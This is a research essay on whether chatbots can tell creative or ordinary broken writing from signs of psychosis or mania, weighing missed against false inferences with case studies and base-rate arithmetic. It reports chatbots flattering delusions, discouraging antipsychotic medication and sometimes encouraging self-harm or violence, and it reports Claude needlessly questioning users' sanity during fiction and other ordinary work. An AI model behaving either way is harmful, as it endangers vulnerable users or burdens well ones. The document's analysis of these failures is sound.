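The writers sorted objects into loose categories, much as the patients with mania did, but their reasons were less private and more inventive. Andreasen and Powers called this "controlled flights of fancy". The writers were much better educated than the patients, which may explain some of the difference, and sorting objects is a different task from writing. But the results suggest that mania is the illness a chatbot would be most likely to confuse with creativity.

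### Telling art from illness

The most obvious cue is the user's stated purpose. If a user asks for help with a surreal monologue, the chatbot should expect it to be strange. But many people paste in a poem without saying what it is, and people who are unwell also write poems.

Control over the effect is more informative. An essay in Hektoen International compares a poem by Emily Dickinson with a patient's odd speech, and notes that Dickinson develops the image of a bird into a point about giving. A user might show control by keeping to a rhyme scheme, returning to an image from the opening, or asking for a stranger third line and a plainer fourth. Rhyme alone is weak evidence of control, because people in mania sometimes string words together by sound. Relying on control is also unfair to beginners, whose poems may wander because they haven't learned to finish one.

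The answers that Andreasen and Powers printed show that people with mental illness, like healthy writers, can explain the odd connections they make. A writer put an apple with a block of wood that had a nail in it, because the apple stood for life and the block for a coffin. A patient with mania put a ball with a toy dog "for the dog to chase". A patient with schizophrenia put a screwdriver, nails and pliers with a lock because they were all reminders of Uncle Bill's workshop. All three explanations make sense, and the writer's is the oddest. The patient with mania stood out more for chewing up half a candle and spitting it onto the desk, which a chatbot would not see.

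A user's return to plain prose is probably the best cue, because it lets a model compare users with themselves rather than with other people. A poet who has just written about a clock striking butter can usually ask a clear question about a submission deadline. *Speech under stress* (2026) says that everyone sometimes loses track of what they're saying, but that in schizophrenia the problem can persist and disrupt daily life. Still, one clear message can't rule out illness, since disorganised speech comes and goes. The cue also doesn't work for autistic users whose ordinary prose leaves out context, because they have no plainer style to return to.

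### Becoming unwell while writing fiction

Suppose that, with a chatbot's help, a woman is writing a novel about a lighthouse keeper who thinks ships' lights carry messages. The keeper's monologues deliberately drift from one association to another, and the chatbot has drafted about half of them. For two weeks she gives clear instructions, such as "Cut the gull, and end on the lamp." Then her instructions start to sound like the keeper. Late one night she writes, "lamp goes before the baker, he counts the loaves, the loaves count back, put that in."

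Most of the cues no longer help. She still has a purpose, she is still editing, and if the chatbot asks about the loaves, she can say that the keeper thinks in sums. The only change is that her instructions are no longer plain. That could mean she is becoming manic, or that she is absorbed in the character's voice and enjoying herself. The chatbot may also have contributed, because it has been sending her pages of drifting prose, and people often pick up the style of what they read.

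In later work, Andreasen found that 24 of 30 creative writers had experienced a mood disorder, compared with 9 of 30 similar people in other occupations. The sample was small and included only one kind of writer, but the result suggests that a chatbot shouldn't assume strange prose is harmless just because its author is talented.

What she says is likely to reveal more than how she says it. Suppose her next message is, "the lamp outside has started doing it too." She may mean a lamp in the story or one on her street. The chatbot can stop speaking as the keeper and ask, "Is that the lamp in the book, or one outside your home?" If it is in the book, they can continue the story. If she says that the street lamp is sending her messages, the chatbot should stop writing the scene and respond to her as it would to anyone else who said that.

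But she may never mention her own street. If everything she writes stays inside the story, the chatbot can't reliably tell whether she is becoming ill or writing well, though a friend in the same room might notice that she hasn't eaten. The chatbot can still keep its own comments on the draft plain, so that at least part of the conversation isn't from the keeper's point of view.

### Ordinary broken text

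Most broken text in chat probably has ordinary causes. People who use image generators learn to write in fragments, such as "bakery logo, no wheat, 70s, warm", and carry the habit over to chatbots. Users paste only the bottom half of an email, or three cells from a spreadsheet. A person with dyslexia may let autocorrect turn "definitely" into "defiantly". Someone finishing a night shift may leave out a verb. Some users type nonsense to get a playful reply, or to see if the chatbot will diagnose them.

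Even people who are trying to write clearly make plenty of mistakes. *Latent mechanisms of language disorganization relate to specific dimensions of psychopathology* asked people online to type out the story of Cinderella and a daily routine, in at least 100 words each. Each word disappeared once they had typed it, so they couldn't correct it. About 5% of the words were misspelled or weren't words at all, and the researchers deleted these before scoring the texts. If a chatbot deleted such words from the message "trians thurs b4 lunch", only "lunch" would remain.

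Age also affects how coherent people's language is. Mota and colleagues note that loose associations and illogical thinking are normal in healthy children under about seven. A six-year-old with a parent's phone might write, "can a shark be a nurse my tooth came out". The chatbot should consider that the user may be a child long before it considers psychosis. *Poor coherence in older people's speech* describes people who were not psychiatric patients, and attributes their lower coherence to difficulty choosing what is relevant and drawing on knowledge of what words mean.

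How disordered a text seems can depend on who reads it. In *Cloze analysis in schizophrenic speech*, raters tried to guess missing words in transcripts. Speech from patients with thought disorder was clearly harder to predict than other people's when the raters had less education, but the difference was smaller with better-educated raters. Language models may differ in the same way, so the number of users a company flags could depend partly on which model it uses.

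### What asking can resolve

Asking "what did you mean?" works well when the only problem is a missing fact. The autistic user can explain what a 158 is, the office worker can paste the rest of the email, and the user who was joking can say so.

A specific question is usually better than an open one. Miles and colleagues recommend that clinicians who assess autistic people for psychosis use tools that ask for concrete examples, because vague questions are easy to misinterpret. "Do you want to know how many carriages the 9:14 has?" is easier to answer than "Can you tell me more?" If a user shares a poem, the chatbot should ask what they want done with it, since many poets can't say exactly what a line means and don't want to.

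A chatbot can infer much less about the user's health from the answer. The man who thought of Uncle Bill's workshop gave a good explanation while ill enough to be in hospital. A healthy person may give a bad explanation because they're half asleep, or none because they've closed the app to catch a train. A chatbot that asks to find out whether someone is psychotic will therefore have trouble interpreting the reply.

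## The harms of missed and false inferences

A chatbot that judges people's health from how they write can miss someone who is ill or suspect someone who is well. Researchers have paid far more attention to missed illness, because since 2025 doctors and journalists have described people who became psychotic or manic while using chatbots heavily. Software that looks for incoherence would have missed these people if they stated their delusions in clear sentences.

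### How ChatGPT answered psychotic prompts

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested how often ChatGPT replies badly to signs of psychosis. They wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send and paired each with a control message of similar length and sentence structure but without the psychotic element. In late August 2025 they entered every message once into each of three versions of ChatGPT, starting a new chat each time. Two clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

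The table gives the odds ratio of a worse rating for replies to psychotic messages compared with replies to control messages. The last column is hypothetical and shows what each ratio would mean if 10% of the replies to control messages had fallen short.

| Version | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Psychotic messages answered badly, if 10% of controls were |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free version | 43.37 | 18.44 to 112.80 | 83% |
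| GPT-4o | 14.15 | 6.12 to 37.23 | 61% |
| GPT-5 Auto | 9.08 | 4.24 to 21.02 | 50% |

The headline figure in Dolan's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026) comes from an analysis of all three versions together. It is also an odds ratio, so it overstates how much more likely a bad reply was, though the true gap is still very large. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the study may understate the problem, because it used single messages and chatbots tend to get worse in long conversations. But OpenAI has since replaced the models the researchers tested.

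Sixteen of the 79 psychotic messages represented disorganised communication. In an exploratory analysis, these messages and the grandiose ones were more likely to get inappropriate replies than the delusional ones. The abstract gives no separate figure for the disorganised messages.

How strongly this supports the view that chatbots should pay more attention to form depends on what the raters considered a good reply. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), responding well to psychosis involves recognising it, not reinforcing it, acknowledging the urgency and offering resources, and the researchers hope to assess each separately in future. A reply that gave the writer of the train message the right train and nothing else would reinforce nothing, but it would do none of the other three. On the middle view, it would be a good reply.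 The low ratings may therefore partly reflect the disputed assumption that a chatbot should infer illness from disorganised writing.

It is also unclear how disorganised the 16 messages were, because the researchers' dataset, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025), contains the ratings but not the messages. Other researchers can request the messages.

One grandiose message is public because the psychiatrist David Gratzer quoted it in his newsletter. The user writes that a "cosmic council" has appointed them to guide humanity into a new era, and asks what their priorities should be. ChatGPT called this an "incredible—and profound—calling" and suggested starting with unity and empathy. The reply is alarming, but the user's sentences are short, clear and on one subject, so they would have scored as coherent.

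### Delusions in clear sentences

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of what people type when a chatbot reinforces their delusions. It analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages using 28 codes, such as the user expressing a delusion or the chatbot misrepresenting itself as sentient.

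None of the 28 codes covers incoherent writing. The team had reason to look for it, since it included a psychiatrist and drew on two symptom scales that both rate disorganised thinking. They started with 53 codes and kept the ones that were common or worrying. The lack of a code for incoherence is only weak evidence that it was not prominent in the logs, because the researchers set out to study delusions and excluded logs that showed none, which would have left out anyone who became disorganised without expressing strange beliefs.

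The messages the researchers quote are strange but easy to follow. One user asks, "can you list my powers I have currently in my body". Another is sure that others are watching. The researchers chose these quotations to illustrate beliefs, so they probably favoured readable ones. The logs may contain less readable messages, and the researchers describe one user and the chatbot as talking in obscure metaphors. But the content of the quoted messages was enough, without any evidence from their form, to suggest that these users might be in trouble.

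Users also said what they were thinking in the most dangerous messages, and better detection of incoherence would not have corrected the chatbots' replies. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, such as "I don't want to be here anymore." The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

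*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a Danish university student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then turned to it for advice on self-development. Within eight weeks he was severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he could protect Europe from American tariffs with a method he had found for predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He agreed to enter hospital when his behaviour became increasingly erratic. Seven months after leaving, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

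The case abstract describes what he believed and did, but not how he spoke or typed. Mania often affects speech, so his messages may well have changed. But a claim to have a secret method for protecting Europe from tariffs would have been a much clearer warning than a change in how his sentences connected.

The largest hospital study also doesn't answer the question about form. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of them, or 61%, were in their first psychotic episode. That percentage describes only these 28 patients, not how often chatbots play a part in first episodes. The researchers found cases by searching clinicians' notes for AI-related words, so they would have missed any patient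 whose clinician never asked about AI. They did not read chat logs or report how the patients spoke. Seven of the 28 had schizophrenia and seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, so some of them probably had disordered speech.

Twenty-four of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment, including at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode. This makes arranging monitoring in advance a little more promising than it seemed earlier, because many people in a first episode may already know a clinician who could raise the subject.

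Hamilton Morrin, the psychosis researcher who doubts that anyone can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript, says these cases tend to lack disordered thought. Futurism reports that he and colleagues at King's College London examined more than a dozen cases and found clear delusions, but no hallucinations or disordered thoughts of the kind expected in a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. Other published accounts also describe far more delusions than thought disorder. Researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and, according to Neuroscience News, found that the harm linked to chatbots was mainly worsened delusions, with some possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

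This pattern may partly come from how researchers define the problem. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for cases in which intensive chatbot use is associated with delusional thinking. Such a definition excludes someone whose messages became disorganised but who expressed no delusions. Journalists also have less reason to write about a person who became hard to follow than about one who fell in love with a chatbot or claimed to have invented faster-than-light travel. The cases therefore show that serious harm can occur in fluent conversations, but not how often it occurs in incoherent ones.

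### Counterexamples in mania

Some patients did have disordered speech by the time they reached hospital, and most of them were manic or possibly manic. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. In the emergency department his speech was fast, pressured and overly detailed, and it jumped between ideas. Morrin's general claim about these cases therefore has exceptions, including this one, which he co-reported.

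The patient gave his doctors the transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. He had asked whether he had "completed life", whether he had created a parallel universe, what mania was, and why he was in hospital. ChatGPT told him he was not broken but expanding. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice.

Shah and Morrin analysed the content of his conversations with ChatGPT, but not whether his typed messages were coherent. His messages may have been as scattered as his speech. But he had mentioned his insomnia, asked about mania and said he was in hospital, so ChatGPT had plenty of content to respond to. He later reported that another language model, given the same prompt, had suggested talking to a doctor.

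*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who stayed up all night using ChatGPT to try to find a digital version of her dead brother. She already had a 36-hour sleep deficit from being on call. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later, doctors admitted her to hospital, agitated and disorganised, with pressured speech and racing ideas.

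This case could support watching for changes in form, because her speech was disordered so soon after the conversation. If her typing deteriorated during the night, a chatbot could have detected it by comparing her later messages with her earlier ones. The psychiatrists reviewed her chat logs but did not report whether her typing changed. They described her requests, including one for ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy" to unlock information about her brother. That request, together with her lack of sleep, would have been a reason for the chatbot to suggest stopping for the night.

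*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion that came and went, and bizarre behaviour. She had pressured speech, grandiose delusions, hallucinations, a fast heartbeat and a slight fever. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

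Three months of messages would have given a chatbot an unusually good record of how the girl normally wrote. A sudden change in her writing could have mattered, because confusion and fever can come from a physical illness, a possibility her doctors investigated extensively. An exception for sudden breakdowns of language might help in a case like this, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the confusion showed in her typing.

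The table brings these cases together. It separates speech, which clinicians heard, from typing, which is usually all a chatbot has.

| Source | Main beliefs | Speech at assessment | Form of typed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, 19 users | Sentient chatbots, invented science, special powers | Not assessed | Not coded; quoted messages are mostly easy to follow |
| Munkholm and Østergaard | A method for protecting Europe from tariffs | Not described in the abstract | Not described in the abstract |
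| Vanderbilt study, 28 patients | Varied | Not reported | Researchers did not use chat logs |
| Shah and Morrin | Spiritual awakening, perfected brain | Pressured, jumping between ideas | Not assessed |
| Pierre and colleagues | Contact with a dead brother | Pressured, jumping between ideas | Not assessed |
| Aquilina | Grandiose delusions, thoughts broadcast to others | Pressured | Not described in the abstract |

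In every case where clinicians described disordered speech, the patient had also told a chatbot about strange beliefs or asked it about the supernatural. Software that judged the form of the patient's speech might have raised an alarm earlier, but nobody has shown that it would have. Pressured speech, the sign all three patients shared, is also hard to recognise in text.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, are right that current safety filters mostly catch obvious dangers and miss early signs, namely beliefs that gradually strengthen as the user and the chatbot agree with each other. A developer could look for this by comparing what a user believes at the start of a conversation with what they believe 200 messages later. That would be an inference from content, and it would work for fluent users too.

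They also warn that chatbots may perform worse when a mental health condition makes people communicate in unusual ways, which is another reason for developers to test replies to disorganised messages.

### What a false suspicion can do

Researchers have documented much less about the harms of being wrongly suspected, so most of what follows is reasoning about likely effects, supported in places by evidence from clinics.

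Suppose a man had a psychotic episode three years ago and has been well since. At work, he pastes half a staff rota into a chatbot and writes, "not that one the late one, swap her." The chatbot asks if he has been feeling confused lately. Someone who has never been ill might laugh at the question, but this man might spend the evening worrying that he is relapsing, or wondering whether his colleagues have noticed something too.

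He may then start checking every message before he sends it, or ask another program to tidy his writing. Either would make the chatbot less useful to him. People who were becoming ill and wanted to hide it could do the same, which would make the detector less useful to its developer.

It would be worse if he stopped telling the chatbot things. If it responds to a messy sentence about a rota by asking about his mental health, he may decide not to mention that he has slept badly all week, which would be far more useful to know than the form of his sentence. A chatbot that infers illness from form could therefore lose some of the disclosures that let it help people who really are ill.

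Suspicion may also lead to worse answers. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier study in which chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions, and Dohnány and colleagues say that models can pick up such prejudice from their training data. A model that suspects psychosis might therefore take a user less seriously. Suppose a user whose chatbot has "possible psychosis" in its memory says that the landlord has been entering the flat while they are out. Landlords do sometimes enter without permission, and the user needs to know their rights, but the model may treat the complaint as paranoia and ask how they are feeling instead.

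Being suspected of illness can also harm people who are ill. The woman who was looking for her brother believed that ChatGPT was testing her and, during a later episode, that it was taking over her phone. Three of the users Moore and colleagues studied felt that someone was watching them. If a chatbot told such a person that it had noticed something odd in how they wrote, it might strengthen their fear, which would be partly accurate because the chatbot had been monitoring their writing.

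Psychiatrists have argued over similar harms in the care of people at high risk of psychosis. Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association considered making milder psychotic symptoms an official diagnosis. Critics objected that most people given the label would never develop psychosis, and that they might suffer stigma or take antipsychotics they didn't need. Supporters also had a reasonable case, since many of these people were already distressed and a diagnosis could help them get care. The association instead listed the proposed diagnosis as a condition for further study.

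That defence is weaker for chatbots. People who attend a high-risk clinic have usually asked for help or been referred because of a problem, so they may benefit from talking to someone even if they never develop psychosis. A person who only asked a chatbot for a train time or a rota change may have no problem, so they would benefit much less from a false suspicion.

### When the inference leads to action

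A false inference does more harm if the chatbot does more than ask a question. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, hopes to find markers of mental health crises in chat logs. In MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis*, he suggests that companies could use them to restrict access to chatbots or, for children, to alert parents. An alert could have helped the 13-year-old girl whose parents discovered her messages only after taking her phone. But if software mistakes a teenager's surreal poem for a sign of crisis, the teenager may have to explain private writing to frightened parents.

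Shah and Morrin describe a case in which clinicians were careful about restricting a patient's access to ChatGPT even though he was certainly ill. His care plan banned it temporarily, and his doctors kept the ban under review. They recognised that it limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights, but considered it justified because he lacked the capacity to decide about using the chatbot and it might be making him worse. An automatic cut-off triggered by disorganised writing would have none of these protections unless a developer added them.

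A false alert would rarely lead directly to compulsory treatment, because a clinician would examine the person first and probably see that they were well. But the person might already have had police come to their home or spent a night in an emergency department. They might also find it hard to convince a worried relative that nothing was wrong.

### Claude's long-conversation reminder

A 2025 dispute over Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gives some idea of how people react when a chatbot is told to look for illness. Users discovered that Anthropic was adding instructions, called the long-conversation reminder, to their messages in long chats. They got Claude to reproduce the text and posted it online.

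According to the posted text, the reminder told Claude not to open with praise and to assess users' theories critically. It also told Claude to watch for signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or the world) or loss of contact with reality, even in a conversation that had begun sensibly. If Claude noticed any, it was to share its concerns openly, as in the system prompts described earlier.

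Users complained on Reddit and elsewhere that Claude had become cold or suspicious partway through ordinary work. Some said it had questioned their mental health and suggested they see a therapist while they were writing fiction or developing an idea. These accounts come from people who chose to complain, so they don't show how often this happened. In some cases, Claude's concern may have been justified.

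The length of the chat triggered the reminder, which did not instruct Claude to look for incoherent writing. Anthropic had a reasonable basis for using length, since many of the worst delusional conversations have been very long. One of those studied by Moore and colleagues ran to 5,067 messages. But novelists, programmers and researchers also have long conversations, and the reminder instructed Claude to look for illness in those too.

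A trigger based on form would flag different people but could cause similar complaints. A model told to look for psychosis may start to see it in a bold theory or an odd metaphor. Users usually can't see the instruction, so they know only that a model that had been helping them has suddenly begun to question their sanity.

In system prompts published since late 2025, Anthropic has told Claude to follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise to continue as normal. This is a sensible correction, because the reminder's arrival no longer counts as a reason for concern in itself. But Claude still has to decide when the reminder is relevant, and that decision can involve the same inference.

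### Switching models without asking

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before answering. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o complained that a different model was answering some of their messages without their consent. Many of them paid for ChatGPT partly to keep using GPT-4o. Some said that harmless emotional remarks had triggered the switch and that ChatGPT was treating them like children.

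Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Users could therefore find out about a switch only if they already suspected one. As with the complaints about Claude, the number of angry posts is not a reliable measure of how often ChatGPT misjudged a message.

Switching to another model has advantages over voicing concern. It avoids accusing the user of being ill, and it lasts only as long as the sensitive messages do. If the other model gives a better answer, a user who was wrongly flagged may lose very little. But a user who isn't told about the switch can't correct the mistake. Someone who relies on one model's familiar tone may also feel abandoned when it changes during a painful conversation.

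The benefit of switching models depends on whether the replacement is better. The Vanderbilt researchers cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusions. But Jutla told Dolan that his team found no meaningful difference between GPT-4o and the paid version of GPT-5 in August 2025. That test used GPT-5 Auto rather than the reasoning model OpenAI had in mind, so it doesn't prove that switching was useless. The woman in the San Francisco case found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o, but she became psychotic again while using it.

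### Comparing the harms

Failing to notice that someone is seriously ill can be far worse than asking a healthy person an unnecessary question. The table compares these two mistakes more fully.

| | Missing an illness | Suspecting an illness wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From a delay in getting help to suicide or violence | From irritation to an unwanted visit by police or loss of access |
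| Frequency | Unknown; hospital records capture only some cases | Unknown; user complaints give no rate |
| Reversibility | Many patients recover, but death and some losses are permanent | A question is soon over; a stored label or lost trust can last |
| Who bears it | People who are ill, their families and sometimes strangers | Mostly healthy people whose writing is unusual or who have been ill before |

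The harms of missed illness also fall unevenly. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the free version of ChatGPT gave the worst replies. Dolan notes that people at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor, so those most in need of a good reply may be the least able to pay for one. Earlier evidence suggests that false suspicion based on form would fall most heavily on people who use dialect, write in a second language or communicate in an autistic way. Some people could face both harms. For example, a poor second-language speaker who is becoming psychotic could get a bad reply to a delusion and also be questioned mistakenly about an ordinary sentence.

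The harms of false suspicion, though, should be weighed only against the harms that inferring illness from form could prevent. Such an inference can prevent harm only if the person's writing is disordered, the content has not already given the chatbot enough reason to act, and the chatbot's response makes a difference. Most of the published cases don't meet the second condition, because the users had described their powers, their discoveries or their suicidal thoughts, and the chatbots had replied badly. Developers could prevent much of that harm by improving how models respond to what people say, without putting anyone under suspicion for how they write.

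Mania is the most likely exception, since it can change how someone speaks within days, and the change may show in text before the person mentions a delusion. But a manic user often mentions not sleeping, quitting a job or having a brilliant plan. The form of their speech would add the most information when they mention none of these, and the published cases do not include such a person.

Researchers could find out whether such people exist. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that the university's psychiatrists hope to use chat logs to understand these episodes. To settle the question of form, they would need raters to score how disordered the messages were without knowing when each patient became ill. They would also need to check whether the form changed before the content became worrying, and compare the results with logs from healthy people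 who write at night, in fragments or in a second language.

The effects of false suspicion would be easier to study. With users' agreement, a company could randomly assign its chatbot to answer hard-to-follow messages either by asking only what the user meant or by also asking whether they are all right. It could then measure whether people in the second group came back less often, disclosed less or felt ashamed, and whether any got help they would not otherwise have sought. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, although companies already run many experiments on how their chatbots reply.

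## How often an alarm would be right, and what it would justify

The harm from false suspicion also depends on how often it happens. Few chatbot users show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week. When a condition is this rare, software can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### How many users show signs of illness

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about one in 1,400, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. According to the internet ethicist Irina Raicu, OpenAI's chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

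This number comes from OpenAI's own attempts to detect such conversations, not from examining people, so it includes any detection mistakes, and OpenAI warns that it may "change materially". If 0.07% is the share of users the system flags, and the system catches 80% of real cases but also flags one in 2,000 unaffected users, then only about 0.025% of users would show signs of illness, and most of the flags would be false. If the system instead flagged nobody wrongly but missed half the real cases, the true figure would be 0.14%. The estimate also covers more than incoherent writing, because OpenAI's guides include delusions.

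No company seems to have published a newer estimate for psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new percentage. OpenAI has since reported more than 1 billion in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* gives 1.2 billion and notes that someone with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once.

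Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude interactions from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for "reality distortion" in roughly one conversation in 1,300. That rate is close to OpenAI's figure, but it is a share of conversations rather than people, and a chatbot can mislead someone who is mentally well.

### The share of alarms that would be right

Positive predictive value (PPV) depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of people who have the condition:

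PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to 800 million users, 0.07% of whom show signs of illness, with a sensitivity of 80%. Even a specificity of 80% is well above the 58% that Zhu and colleagues found when a language model rated interviews. Nobody has shown that software can judge the form of chat messages as accurately as the other two rows require.

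| Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 448,000 | 160 million | 0.28% |
| 99% | 448,000 | 8 million | 5.3% |
| 99.9% | 448,000 | 0.8 million | 36% |

At 80% specificity, only about one alarm in 360 is right. Raising specificity to 99% removes 95% of the false alarms, but about 19 in 20 of the remaining alarms are still false. A larger user base doesn't change these percentages, but at 80% specificity, having 1.2 billion users would raise the number of false alarms from 160 million to 240 million.

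These percentages are too high for software that looks only at form. If a third of the 560,000 people write incoherently, fewer than 2% of alarms would be right at 99% specificity. If the software judges single messages, even fewer would be right, under 1%, because only 0.01% of messages show signs of illness.

Many more people have a psychotic or bipolar disorder than the 0.07% who show signs of one to ChatGPT in a particular week. If the calculation used a share ten times higher, 36% of alarms would be right at 99% specificity. That figure assumes software would still detect 80% of people with a disorder. Many of the extra people are probably well at the time, or well enough to write normally, so software could not detect that many from how they write.

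Flags can be right more often in a test than in use if the condition is more common in the test set. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes software that looks for several kinds of crisis in text. For psychosis it had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 99%, and 94% of its flags were right. Judging by the reported errors, about one in seven examples in the test set concerned psychosis. If one in 1,400 had, only about 6% of the flags would have been right. The reported range for the specificity is 98% to 99.5%, so the 6% could be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

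Showing that specificity is higher than 99% takes a lot of data. Under the statistical "rule of three", if a test makes no errors in n cases, its true error rate is probably below 3/n. A developer would therefore need to test 3,000 healthy users with no false alarms to show that specificity exceeds 99.9%. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with an AI about mental health, uses the same rule for missed cases. Even if clinicians found no missed risk in its random sample of 600 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, about seven times OpenAI's 0.07%.

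An alarm also tends to be less likely to be right when the software misjudges a group more often, as may happen with people who write in a dialect or a second language. Suppose the software wrongly flags 2% of healthy users who write in a particular dialect, but only 1% of other healthy users. If illness is equally common in both groups, 2.7% of alarms are right for dialect users, compared with 5.3% for everyone else. If illness were twice as common among dialect users, the percentages would match, but a healthy dialect user would still be twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

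### Screening the public with questionnaires

In *Using Online Screening in the General Population to Detect Participants*, McDonald, Christoforidou and colleagues (2018) used questionnaires to screen the public in Scotland for people at high risk of psychosis. They invited people through university emails, posters and letters from family doctors. About 2,300 people completed the PQ-16, which asks 16 questions about mild psychotic experiences, and a second short questionnaire. On the PQ-16, 52% reached the cut-off of six "yes" answers.

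The researchers invited 1,787 people to an interview and interviewed 356. They found 101 people at high risk of psychosis and another 8 already in a first episode who had not been in contact with mental health services. Finding those eight supports the view that screening can reach people whom clinics miss.

But the PQ-16 was poor at identifying who was at risk. Its sensitivity was 81% and its specificity was 44%. About 21% of the people in that analysis met the risk criteria, and this rose to only 29% among those who screened positive. Only one in five of the people invited to an interview came, which suggests that many users would also ignore a chatbot's advice to see a doctor.

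The same questionnaire did much better among people already seeking mental health care. *Neurophysiology for Detection of High Risk for Psychosis* reports a sensitivity and specificity of 87% in that group, with 44% of positive results correct. So specificity itself fell when researchers moved from the clinic to the public. A likely reason, according to *Addressing the elephant in the screening room*, is that some of the questions may capture normal experiences. Ellman, Schiffman and Mittal (2020) similarly objected in *Community Psychosis Risk Screening* that researchers had tested American questionnaires only on people in clinics or seeking treatment. Software trained to recognise disordered speech from patients could lose specificity in the same way when it is used on ordinary chat.

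*Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis* (Loch, Ara and colleagues, 2025) tested the questionnaires on young adults in São Paulo who were not seeking help. Of the 174 people the researchers interviewed after a high combined score, 75 (43%) were at high risk. However, the sample consisted mostly of high scorers, and the researchers say the results should not be applied to the general population.

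With the best cut-off, the PQ-16 had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 54%. Loch and colleagues assumed that 7% of people this age are at high risk, in which case about 12% of positive results would be right. They also cite a review that put the figure in the community at 1.7%, which would lower that share to 3%. Being at high risk is far more common than showing signs of an emergency in a given week, so a chatbot looking for such signs would have a harder task than these questionnaires. The people who completed the questionnaires had also agreed to answer questions about their minds.

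### Adding content, time and number of messages

A chatbot would not have to rely on form alone. It also has the content of the messages and may know what time it is and how much the user has been writing. Bayes' rule shows how much each signal adds. Each one multiplies the odds of illness by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the signal is among people who are ill than among people who are not:

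new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A prevalence of 0.07% means odds of about 1 to 1,428. If software flags 80% of ill users and 1% of others, its likelihood ratio is 80. The odds that a flagged user is ill are then 80 to 1,428, which is the 5.3% probability in the table.

Heavy use is one possible extra signal. The 19 people Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages each with chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 first-hand and second-hand reports of harm, of which 23% mentioned intensive use and 16% loss of sleep. If 5% of other users chat as intensively, this signal has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, and adding it to the alarm raises the probability of illness from 5.3% to 20%. If 20% of other users do, the probability rises only to 6%. We can't tell from reports of harm which figure is closer,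 because they don't include ordinary users.

Requiring both signals would also miss most ill users. If 23% of them chat intensively, sensitivity would fall from 80% to about 18%.

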